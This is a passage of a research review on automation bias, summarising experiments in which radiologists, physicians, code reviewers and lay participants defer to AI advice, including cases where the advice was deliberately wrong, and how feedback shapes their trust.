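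Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without the AI, or 11 fixations instead of about 12 over a 25-second reading. Fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues link this to the false alarms in their abstract, but AuntMinnie links it to the missed cancers. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib interprets the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. That is plausible, but one fewer fixation per reading is a small change compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers that readers had found alone. Readers may have looked at some of the tumors and dismissed them.

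An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had a more favorable result. According to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the work, the 12 screening radiologists, from ten institutions, detected cancer more accurately with the AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because an AI that marks most cancers can usually direct a radiologist's attention to the right place and still draw it away from the few it misses.

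### Advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of what happens when a chatbot gives physicians wrong diagnostic advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

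According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot. Those with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, while those with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower than with error-free advice. The training evidently did not prevent this drop.

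But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and had no group without a chatbot. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis alone could get it right with the correct advice and wrong with the flawed advice, without ever dropping a correct answer. Participants also didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the recommendation. The 29-point difference therefore combines harmful reversals with help that the group given flawed advice didn't receive.

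*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the AI's influence from mistakes that doctors and the AI make independently. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestions and 38.8% of those where they were hidden.

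So the doctors often made the same mistake as an AI whose output they had never seen. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a researcher could have counted all 55.8% as over-reliance. The remaining gap of 17 points was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in matching errors to a large increase. Overall, the doctors were more accurate with the AI, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant as one of its affiliations.

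Some physicians gain little even from access to a very accurate AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a randomized trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those who couldn't scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. It is unclear from the scores whether the physicians rejected correct answers or never obtained them, but they would have scored higher by accepting the model's own answers without question.

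In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They answered again after seeing a model's ten most likely diagnoses, and gave a final answer after reading its reasoning. This sequence is the best one for detecting reversals. Less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, but specialists did not. When the model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians usually did not improve and sometimes did worse. However, a list of ten contradicts a physician less strongly than a single diagnosis would, because the physician's own answer may be on the list.

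### Does experience protect doctors?

More experienced doctors usually follow wrong advice less often, but the difference varies widely. It was largest in the Dratsch experiment, where very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. In the Milan experiment, the most experienced group dropped correct readings in 28.3% of altered cases (17 cases) and the least experienced group in 38.3% (23 cases). Each group had only two people, so one unusually stubborn or trusting radiologist could have produced this difference.

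Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. Each participant judged whether three examinations, drawn from a pool of 21, showed an abnormality, before and after seeing a heatmap and the AI's verdict with its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 and was 99.3% confident in one wrong answer. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students reported changing their minds after the verdict in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%.

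Those falls are net figures, so they understate the number of harmful reversals if other participants switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. The heatmaps alone did not help. On examinations with an abnormality, the two groups' combined accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5% after they saw the heatmap, which is another reason to be cautious about the Milan result.

How far doctors are into their training may also matter. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave 20 radiology residents estimates of cancer risk that were either correct or deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the decline, while the accuracy of those near the end of their training changed little.

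The Barrett's results don't fit this pattern. The four experts dropped 5 of the 18 correct readings that the AI contradicted (28%), about the same rate as the 18 non-experts, who dropped 15 of 52 (29%). When the AI was right to contradict them, experts accepted the correction less often (16 of 57, or 28%) than non-experts did (70 of 183, or 38%). With only four experts, these results may reflect the individuals more than their expertise.

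In the ear study, the professors accepted 65.8% of the AI's contradictions, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. The professors accepted a wrong answer from the AI only twice. But they also rejected corrections they needed, and finished at 89.7% accuracy, below the senior residents' 93.8%, despite starting almost 14 points ahead. When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 16.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the professors. A hospital would still prefer the professors for catching the AI's errors, even though the senior residents made more correct diagnoses.

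### From test sets to patients

The experiments exposed doctors to far more AI errors than they would expect from a tool in clinical use.

| Study | Participants | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | First answer recorded without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 30% | No |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 | 30% | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 47% | Yes, six weeks earlier |
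| ChatGPT trial in Pakistan | 44 | 50% for half the participants, none planted for the rest | No |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | 43% | Yes, just before |
| Roser and colleagues | 22 | 15% | Yes, in a separate round |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 | 5% | Yes, three months earlier |

Researchers have a good reason to use a high AI error rate, since at 5% they would need a great many cases to observe a few reversals. A high rate inflates the number of correct diagnoses that doctors drop, but not necessarily the chance that a doctor gives way each time the AI contradicts one. It could even lower that chance if doctors come to trust the AI less, as Rainey and colleagues' participants did by the end of the study. In clinical use, a radiologist might see hundreds of correct outputs between errors and become less alert, a danger that the radiologist Paola Clauser raises in an editorial that Hall quotes.

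The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the software's error rate. In the earlier example, the software was wrong on only 5% of 1,000 scans, and it contradicted 45 of the radiologist's correct readings and 95 of her wrong ones. If she gave up three in ten of those correct readings, she would lose 13 or 14. She would gain 34 if she accepted correct contradictions as rarely as the endoscopists did, and about 81 at the ear clinicians' rate, so her accuracy would improve in both cases. But she would catch only 63% of the software's errors, compared with 90% if she always held firm.

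Doctors may also behave differently when no patient is waiting for the result. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their readers with the radiologists who had first assessed the same mammograms in routine screening. Those radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, before any AI was involved, readers found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They knew or could guess that the set contained many cancers, and a false alarm would not lead to a biopsy. Many of Rainey and colleagues' participants viewed the X-rays on mobile phones, which would make anyone less sure of what they saw.

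Larger trials with real patients have been more encouraging. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard reading found 5.0. If radiologists had often dismissed cancers because the AI had not marked them, some of those cancers should have surfaced before the next screening round. The rate of cancers surfacing between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign of an overall increase. But MASAI compared totals, so radiologists could have missed some cancers because of the AI while finding a larger number with its help.

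## How does AI advice change what code reviewers find?

In code review, a developer other than the author checks a proposed change to a program for defects before it joins the shared code. The reviewer then approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. This work matters more now that people write less of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. By October the share was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

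AI also reviews code, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can be merged. A human reviewer may start with a list of the AI's comments, as a radiologist may start with a marked scan. In the main experiment on this arrangement, the list changed what reviewers reported but did not help them find more of the serious defects.

### An experiment with 29 developers

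In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed small programs in Java or Python. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs, or about four in each. Some were bugs, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Most were problems like duplicated code or misleading documentation, which make a program harder to maintain.

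The experiment compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Developers either worked unaided, started from a review written by GPT-4, or started from a list that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote that list themselves and presented it as AI-generated, to imitate a much better tool. Developers could delete, reword or add comments.

| | Unaided | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
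|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the list | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but only about 81% of all its issues combined, which suggests that they discarded more from the longer lists. Two outside developers rated how serious the comments were, but not whether they were right, so the 89% could reflect good comments or lenient reviewers. GPT-4's additional comments were mostly minor, and the developers gave them an average severity of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues.

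More worryingly, reviewers who were given GPT-4's reviews seem to have found only about one in seven of the planted issues that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the reviewers ended with 50%. If they had kept the issues GPT-4 found and then found half of the rest, as unaided reviewers did, they would have ended with about 71%.

Part of that shortfall may be because the issues GPT-4 missed were also harder for people to find. The study doesn't report how often unaided reviewers found those issues, but its public data would allow the comparison. The study is also small. In its statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue with GPT-4's review range from half to twice the unaided odds. A reviewer who finds 50% of the issues alone would therefore find roughly 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

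Tufano and colleagues also conclude that reviewers focused on the places the AI had pointed to, because the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments together covered 23% fewer different lines. That comparison exaggerates the effect because everyone who reviewed the same program received the same comments, so their reviews would overlap even if each person had searched the rest of the program thoroughly. A single review covered about as many lines with the AI as without it. Reviewers who received the complete list also added 5.6 issues of their own, about as many as unaided reviewers reported beyond the planted ones. The shortfall on the planted issues is therefore better evidence of narrowed attention than the line count.

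The AI's comments saved no time. Reviews that started from a list of comments took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even when every comment was correct, reviewers still had to read and understand each one and check it against the code. Starting from a list did not make reviewers significantly more confident either. Those who started from GPT-4's comments were about as sure of their work as those who had the complete list, even though they typically missed half of the planted issues and the other group missed almost none.

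### Silence as a verdict

An AI's comments can narrow a reviewer's search even if they don't persuade her of anything false. Each comment gives her a claim to check at a specific line, which uses up some of her limited time. If the comments seem to cover the whole program, she may also assume the remaining lines are sound and pass over one that she would have questioned alone. Because she never forms an objection to that line, she doesn't notice that she disagrees with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same error in aviation and monitoring, where users overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The British mammogram readers who missed more of the unmarked cancers may also have made this error.

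It is reasonable for a reviewer to worry less about a function when the AI flags nothing in it. Suppose a function has a 20% chance of containing a serious bug. If the AI finds 42% of such bugs and never flags a sound function, the chance of a bug in an unflagged function is about 13%. If the AI finds 72%, the chance is between 6% and 7%. The reviewer would be wrong to treat either risk as zero.

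The higher rate is close to what current tools achieve. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. So GPT-4's performance in the 2024 experiment is a poor guide to the AI advice reviewers would get today.

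The AI missed some bugs that people had caught. It found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 79.6% of those they had caught before the change was merged. A team would gain a great deal from the AI if it kept searching as carefully as before, but it would lose about one in five of the bugs it used to catch if it read only the AI's top five comments. The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, and they did worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the program. A human reviewer who moves from one flagged line to the next would also have trouble noticing bugs of that last kind.

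Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers may not realize how little they have understood. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI must first understand it, or the change will probably fail. Someone who approves an AI-written change that has passed the automatic tests faces no such check. The argument is based on general psychology, not on an experiment with code, but it fits the flat confidence ratings that Tufano and colleagues recorded.

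### When the comments come from people

Other people's comments can also steer a reviewer, though an older experiment found that they mainly helped. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of the same type and one of another. Half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

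In one of the changes, the comment was about a missing check for an absent value, which reviewers rarely look for. The second bug of that type was found by 13 of the 21 developers who saw the comment, compared with 2 of the 17 who saw no comment. In the other change, the comment was about a more familiar kind of error and made no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comments to distract developers from the bug of the other type. Across both changes, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment found that bug (63%), compared with 30 of the 42 who didn't (71%). The gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a loss of 20 percentage points or more.

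The two experiments don't show that only machines distract reviewers, because they differed in more than the source of the comments. Spadini's developers saw one comment from a colleague, which doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the rest of the program, while GPT-4's reviews raised almost nine issues on average. Spadini's participants were also looking only for bugs, not for maintenance problems. An AI comment could remind a reviewer of a kind of bug she tends to forget, and a long list from a colleague might narrow her search as much as one from GPT-4.

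### Complexity and the AI label

One experiment varied the stated source of a suggestion while keeping the task the same. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision, which was labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The code was either simple or complex, and the revision was either correct or wrong. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistical support for an effect of the label, or for its effect depending on the code's complexity.

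Complex code makes a revision harder to check, while accepting it takes a single click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related result: in an annotation task with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If effort is the main cause, reviewers would accept a colleague's wrong suggestion just as readily. The participants did not record a judgment before they saw the revision, so those who accepted a wrong one had not necessarily abandoned a correct judgment.

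The label can matter in other settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which developers searched and verified more after learning that an AI had written the code, and their mental workload rose. The label in that study applied to the code itself, while in the larger experiment it applied to a suggested correction, and reviewers may be warier of code from an AI than of a fix from one. The code fragments in Tang's study were also short, so extra checking took relatively little effort.

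### What happens at companies

Field studies record how developers respond to AI comments in their daily work, but rarely whether the comments were right. At the appliance maker Beko, a tool based on GPT-4 commented on developers' pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, analyzed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which came after Beko introduced the tool. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion.

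The developers who wrote the code answered these comments. They presumably thought their changes were good enough to submit, which means many of the comments contradicted their judgment, and they usually deferred to the tool. How often they were right to do so is unknown, because the 73.8% combines real improvements with changes that did nothing or made the code worse. Most of those surveyed saw a minor improvement in quality, but developers also complained of faulty comments and unnecessary corrections. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend differed between projects, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes at the company.

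Acceptance varies widely between settings, and open-source developers have adopted suggestions from AI agents much less often than those from human reviewers. Some of this is under-reliance caused by earlier false alarms. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer recalled that the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Yet 46% of the developers surveyed worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. The respondents offered helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review they reported, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but none for overreliance.

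Developers may also prefer the kind of AI help that is more likely to steer them. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two pull requests. For one, an AI summarized the change and raised possible concerns before the employee began. For the other, the AI only answered questions, a design chosen partly because of Tufano and colleagues' results. Participants generally preferred to have the AI go first, especially when a change was large or the code unfamiliar, which is also when a reviewer would find it hardest to notice what the AI had left out. The study collected opinions and did not count the defects found in each mode.

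### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies recorded reviewers' judgments of the code before showing them the AI's view, so none can give a rate of harmful reversal like the three in ten found among doctors. There appears to be no published experiment in which a developer first judges code correctly and an AI then disputes it. The closest test, Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), used only AI agents. One wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The average score did not change significantly, although review sometimes damaged code that had been correct. More generally, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that little research shows what reviewers do with their concerns when they decide on an AI-written pull request.

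To fill the gap, researchers could ask developers to review short changes alone and record a verdict and a confidence rating for each. An AI would then confidently dispute some of the verdicts, being right half the time, and the developers would decide again. When the AI is wrong, it should sometimes defend buggy code and sometimes criticize sound code, since letting a real bug through usually does more harm than making a needless change. Hidden tests would establish which code was correct. A second group would reconsider the same changes without any AI comment, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. If developers reversed about 30% of the correct verdicts that the AI wrongly disputed, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 such verdicts, and somewhat more if each developer supplied several.

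Code also lets researchers observe deference in a way that mammograms don't, because developers can run it to test an AI's claim. For example, a developer who is told that a function crashes on an empty list can run it on one. If researchers logged what each developer ran before changing her verdict, they could distinguish those who tested the claim from those who simply accepted it. Developers might well resist wrong objections better than doctors do when a quick test can settle the matter, but no better when the alleged bug would appear only in a large system they can't easily run.

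## Does deference grow when the AI contradicts people again and again?

Repetition alone does not seem to make people defer more. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, most participants, who were students and members of the public, deferred to an AI from the first conversation. Their deference changed later mainly when they learned which answers had been right. The longer-run evidence on professionals comes from tennis and baseball officials, whose calls a machine can overturn in front of a crowd.

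### Five conversations with one adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will be on day 10 (the answer is day 9, not day 5).

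Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The researchers warned participants that the model might not always be correct. For each participant, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these and disagreed in the other two. It always disagreed in the fifth, so each person faced three contradictions in a single sitting.

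The table shows how often participants ended the fifth conversation by choosing the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the final question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held with little confidence | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Held with little confidence | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
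| 3 | Correct and held with high confidence | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Correct and held with high confidence | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Held with high confidence | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Held with high confidence | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. When the always-right adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 80% in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The half-right adviser's success rate fell from 77% to 54%, and the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. The rates already differed in the first conversation because the always-right adviser was defending correct answers and the always-wrong adviser was defending incorrect ones.

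The always-wrong adviser's persuasion rate then recovered to 61% in the final conversation. Participants had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but the last question was one they had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched answers on it by chance. A good record made people especially easy to mislead on such questions. When the always-right adviser argued for a false answer in the last conversation, it persuaded 23 of 24 participants (96%).

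The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In the final conversation, the adviser persuaded 89% of students when it had been wrong four times in a row and 90% when it had been right four times. Deference started high and showed no clear trend over the conversations in any group.

These students could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first conversations of the two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those it contradicted when its answer was true and 57% when its answer was false. But without feedback, resisting a false argument did not make people more suspicious of the next one.

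The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most relevant to oversight. Each participant's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 out of 100 on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so any participant it persuaded switched from right to wrong. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded participants in 21% of conversations. Without feedback, it persuaded them in 48%, compared with 38% for the adviser that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance.

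Feedback also made participants more likely to give up correct answers. Those who had seen the adviser proved right four times did so in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Their trust was reasonable given the adviser's record, but it led them to the wrong answer. An overseer of a system that is nearly always right would face the same difficulty, because feedback that leads her to trust it when it is right also makes her less likely to stop its rare mistakes.

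Other participants in this experiment saw a single line stating the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. When participants received feedback, the line changed 25% of final answers if the earlier lines had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. People can evidently learn how reliable a source is without discussion, although conversation persuaded far more of them overall.

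One result does suggest that deference can grow without feedback. In the third experiment, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations, even though nobody confirmed its answers. But the 100% figure comes from only 18 disagreements, and the success rate dropped to 38% on the final question.

### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a newer language model with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 decision-makers, adults recruited online, received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Among decision-makers whose adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans 50%.

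A good record made only the AI more persuasive. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Human advisers may also have explained correct answers too poorly to get credit for them. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those talking to the AI recognized that it was an AI.

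The researchers randomly assigned each human adviser a side to argue, so about half the time the advisers argued against their own original answer. They were also no more expert than the people they advised. A radiologist might trust a senior colleague with a good record much more than participants trusted these strangers.

This experiment is also the best test of whether deference grows after an AI has repeatedly been right. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of all the people it contradicted. In the last, it persuaded 90% of those for whom it had always been right, but the increase was not significant. However, by design, three quarters of the AI's first answers were true and only half of its last ones were, which made it harder to persuade people in the last conversation. In a fairer comparison, where both sets of answers were true about half the time, the AI's success rate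 rose from 74% to 90%. This increase was significant, but it was weaker in another version of the analysis.

None of these participants were experts, and the questions were designed to fool people. In the first two experiments, students got about 49% right, no better than guessing between two options. They were also very confident in many wrong answers, so their confidence was a poor reason to keep their answers. Someone in that position often does well to accept advice, unless they have learned that the adviser is usually wrong.

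Real knowledge may offer more protection. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who gave a correct answer with a confidence of 50, and 60% of those who gave one with a confidence of 90. Among people who started out wrong, the rate fell only from 83% to 77% over the same rise in confidence. The highly confident people who were right may have had better reasons for their answers, so experts might resist better too. But the rate for someone who is right nine times in ten could be quite different from any in the table.

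### Whose record should a disagreement damage?

If a reviewer never learns the correct answers, she can't tell from a disagreement alone whether to think less of the AI or of herself. Suppose she is right on a share *a* of cases and the AI on a share *b*, the answers are yes or no, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

share of disagreements = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

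Swapping *a* and *b* does not change the result. The radiologist and software from the earlier example disagreed on 140 of 1,000 scans, and several very different pairs of accuracies would produce that many disagreements.

| Her accuracy | AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 140 | 68% |
| 95% | 90% | 140 | 32% |
| 86% | 100% | 140 | 100% |
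| 100% | 86% | 140 | 0% |

Suppose she considers only the first two rows possible and starts out 80% sure that the software is the better reader. After 1,000 scans and 140 disagreements, she should still be 80% sure, because both rows predict what she saw equally well. If she had started out 80% sure that she was the better reader, she should also be just as sure afterward. For years, she could see each new contradiction as another mistake by whichever of them she already trusted less.

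Learning the truth in a few disputed cases would help a lot in judging which row is more likely. If the software turned out to be right in seven of ten disagreements, someone who had thought the two rows equally likely should consider the first about 20 times as likely as the second.

A reviewer who already knows her own accuracy can also estimate the AI's accuracy without feedback, by counting how often they disagree. If she is right on 90% of scans, 140 disagreements in 1,000 scans imply that the AI is right on 95%, while 260 imply only 80%. The method fails for someone who is right half the time, because she will disagree with any adviser on half the cases, however accurate it is. The students in the first two Jones experiments were right about half the time. The researchers had also fixed the number of disagreements in the first four conversations, so even a participant who knew her own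 accuracy would have learned nothing by counting them.

Knowing one's own ability matters as much as knowing the AI's. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* reports a controlled experiment in which people who judged their own ability accurately gained more from AI assistance than equally able people who did not. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most.

When people weigh an AI's advice, they use both their confidence in their own judgment and their belief about the AI's accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. Those who were 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave the AI about 0.06 less weight, while those who thought the AI was 20 points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more. Weighing advice this way is reasonable, but it can't correct people's mistaken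 beliefs about their own accuracy or the AI's.

Other clues can partly replace feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without seeing the answers. Anyone who roughly knows the period can tell that an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 knows little about it. Yes-or-no answers give fewer such clues, and a fluent explanation can make a bad answer sound plausible.

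In medicine, the feedback a doctor gets can depend on whether she defers to software. If the software flags a spot as cancer and the radiologist thinks it is harmless but defers, the patient has further tests and the radiologist may learn whether the software was right. But if she suspects cancer and defers to software that finds nothing, the patient may not be tested. The cancer might be found years later at another hospital, and she would never learn that she had been right.

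### When feedback arrives and beliefs stay put

Even prompt feedback may not change how reliable people say an AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

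The researchers compared these reports with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

new belief = (S × first belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

*S* is the number of past observations that the first belief is worth. If a person starts at 70% and *S* is 10, one error should lower her belief to 7/11, or about 64%, and one correct answer should raise it to 8/11, or about 73%.

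On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the rule required (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match it). This average combines the 67.3% of reports that did not change after feedback with the rest, which moved about as far as they should have (a slope of 0.949). The low average therefore need not mean that everyone learns too slowly.

Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged report isn't always a failure to learn. People may round their answers, or not bother to move a slider by two points. The rule also often calls for small changes. In the example above, a correct answer should raise the belief by less than three points, and later answers should move it even less. Leaving out unchanged reports also tends to make the rest look more responsive.

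Some people do seem not to have learned from useful feedback, though. Those whose reported estimates of the AI's accuracy never changed began about 29.5 points away from its actual accuracy and ended just as far away. Everyone else began about 30.5 points away and ended 21.1 points away. The feedback had differed from people's expectations by just as much in the first group as in the second.

Reports were most likely to change when the result was far from what the person expected. This may be partly why people in the Jones experiments learned from only four rounds of feedback, since the researchers had chosen questions that participants felt sure about. A reviewer who expects an AI to be right 95% of the time will find most of its results unsurprising, so her opinion of it may barely change until she learns of an error.

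### First estimates that drift toward the AI

An AI can influence people's judgment of a case before they see its advice on it. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness over three sessions. Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, but over time their first estimates moved closer to it.

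An earlier conference paper by the same team, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail on two such experiments. It describes how 257 business students in South Korea each rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale over about two months. They learned how well they had done only after each session of ten companies, and never on individual cases. The AI was more accurate than the students.

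In the experiment without extra information, the gap between people's first estimates and the AI's shrank by about 0.04 steps with each company rated, or 0.4 steps over a session of ten. In the experiment where participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year, the gap grew by about 0.08 steps per company. The analysis accounted for differences between sessions separately, so both figures describe change within a session. A second source of information may have kept people's first estimates more independent of the AI's.

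The drift could have causes other than deference. People who get better at a task tend to move closer to an adviser that is already good at it, even if they never copy it. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary from the Journal of Management Studies, reports that average accuracy rose steadily over the sessions. One version of the AI also learned from participants' own estimates, and 65 of the 122 people in the experiment without last year's score used that version, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the AI's estimates moved toward theirs.

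In the two conference experiments, participants chose to revise their estimate after seeing the AI's in only 2,520 of 7,710 cases (33%). They were more likely to revise when the two estimates were far apart, but they then moved a smaller share of the distance toward the AI's. According to the researchers' summary, reliance on the advice rose with experience but never became total, and the results were broadly similar for full-time employees.

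For an overseer, the drift could still be a problem that the usual measures don't detect. If a credit analyst learns from an AI that systematically underrates young companies, she may come to underrate them too. She would then disagree with the AI less often and make fewer harmful reversals, because her first answer would already be wrong, but her catch rate would fall. To test for this, researchers could give two groups AIs with different known errors and compare the groups' unaided ratings. If each group had picked up its own AI's errors, that would be evidence of copying rather than a general gain in skill.

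### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

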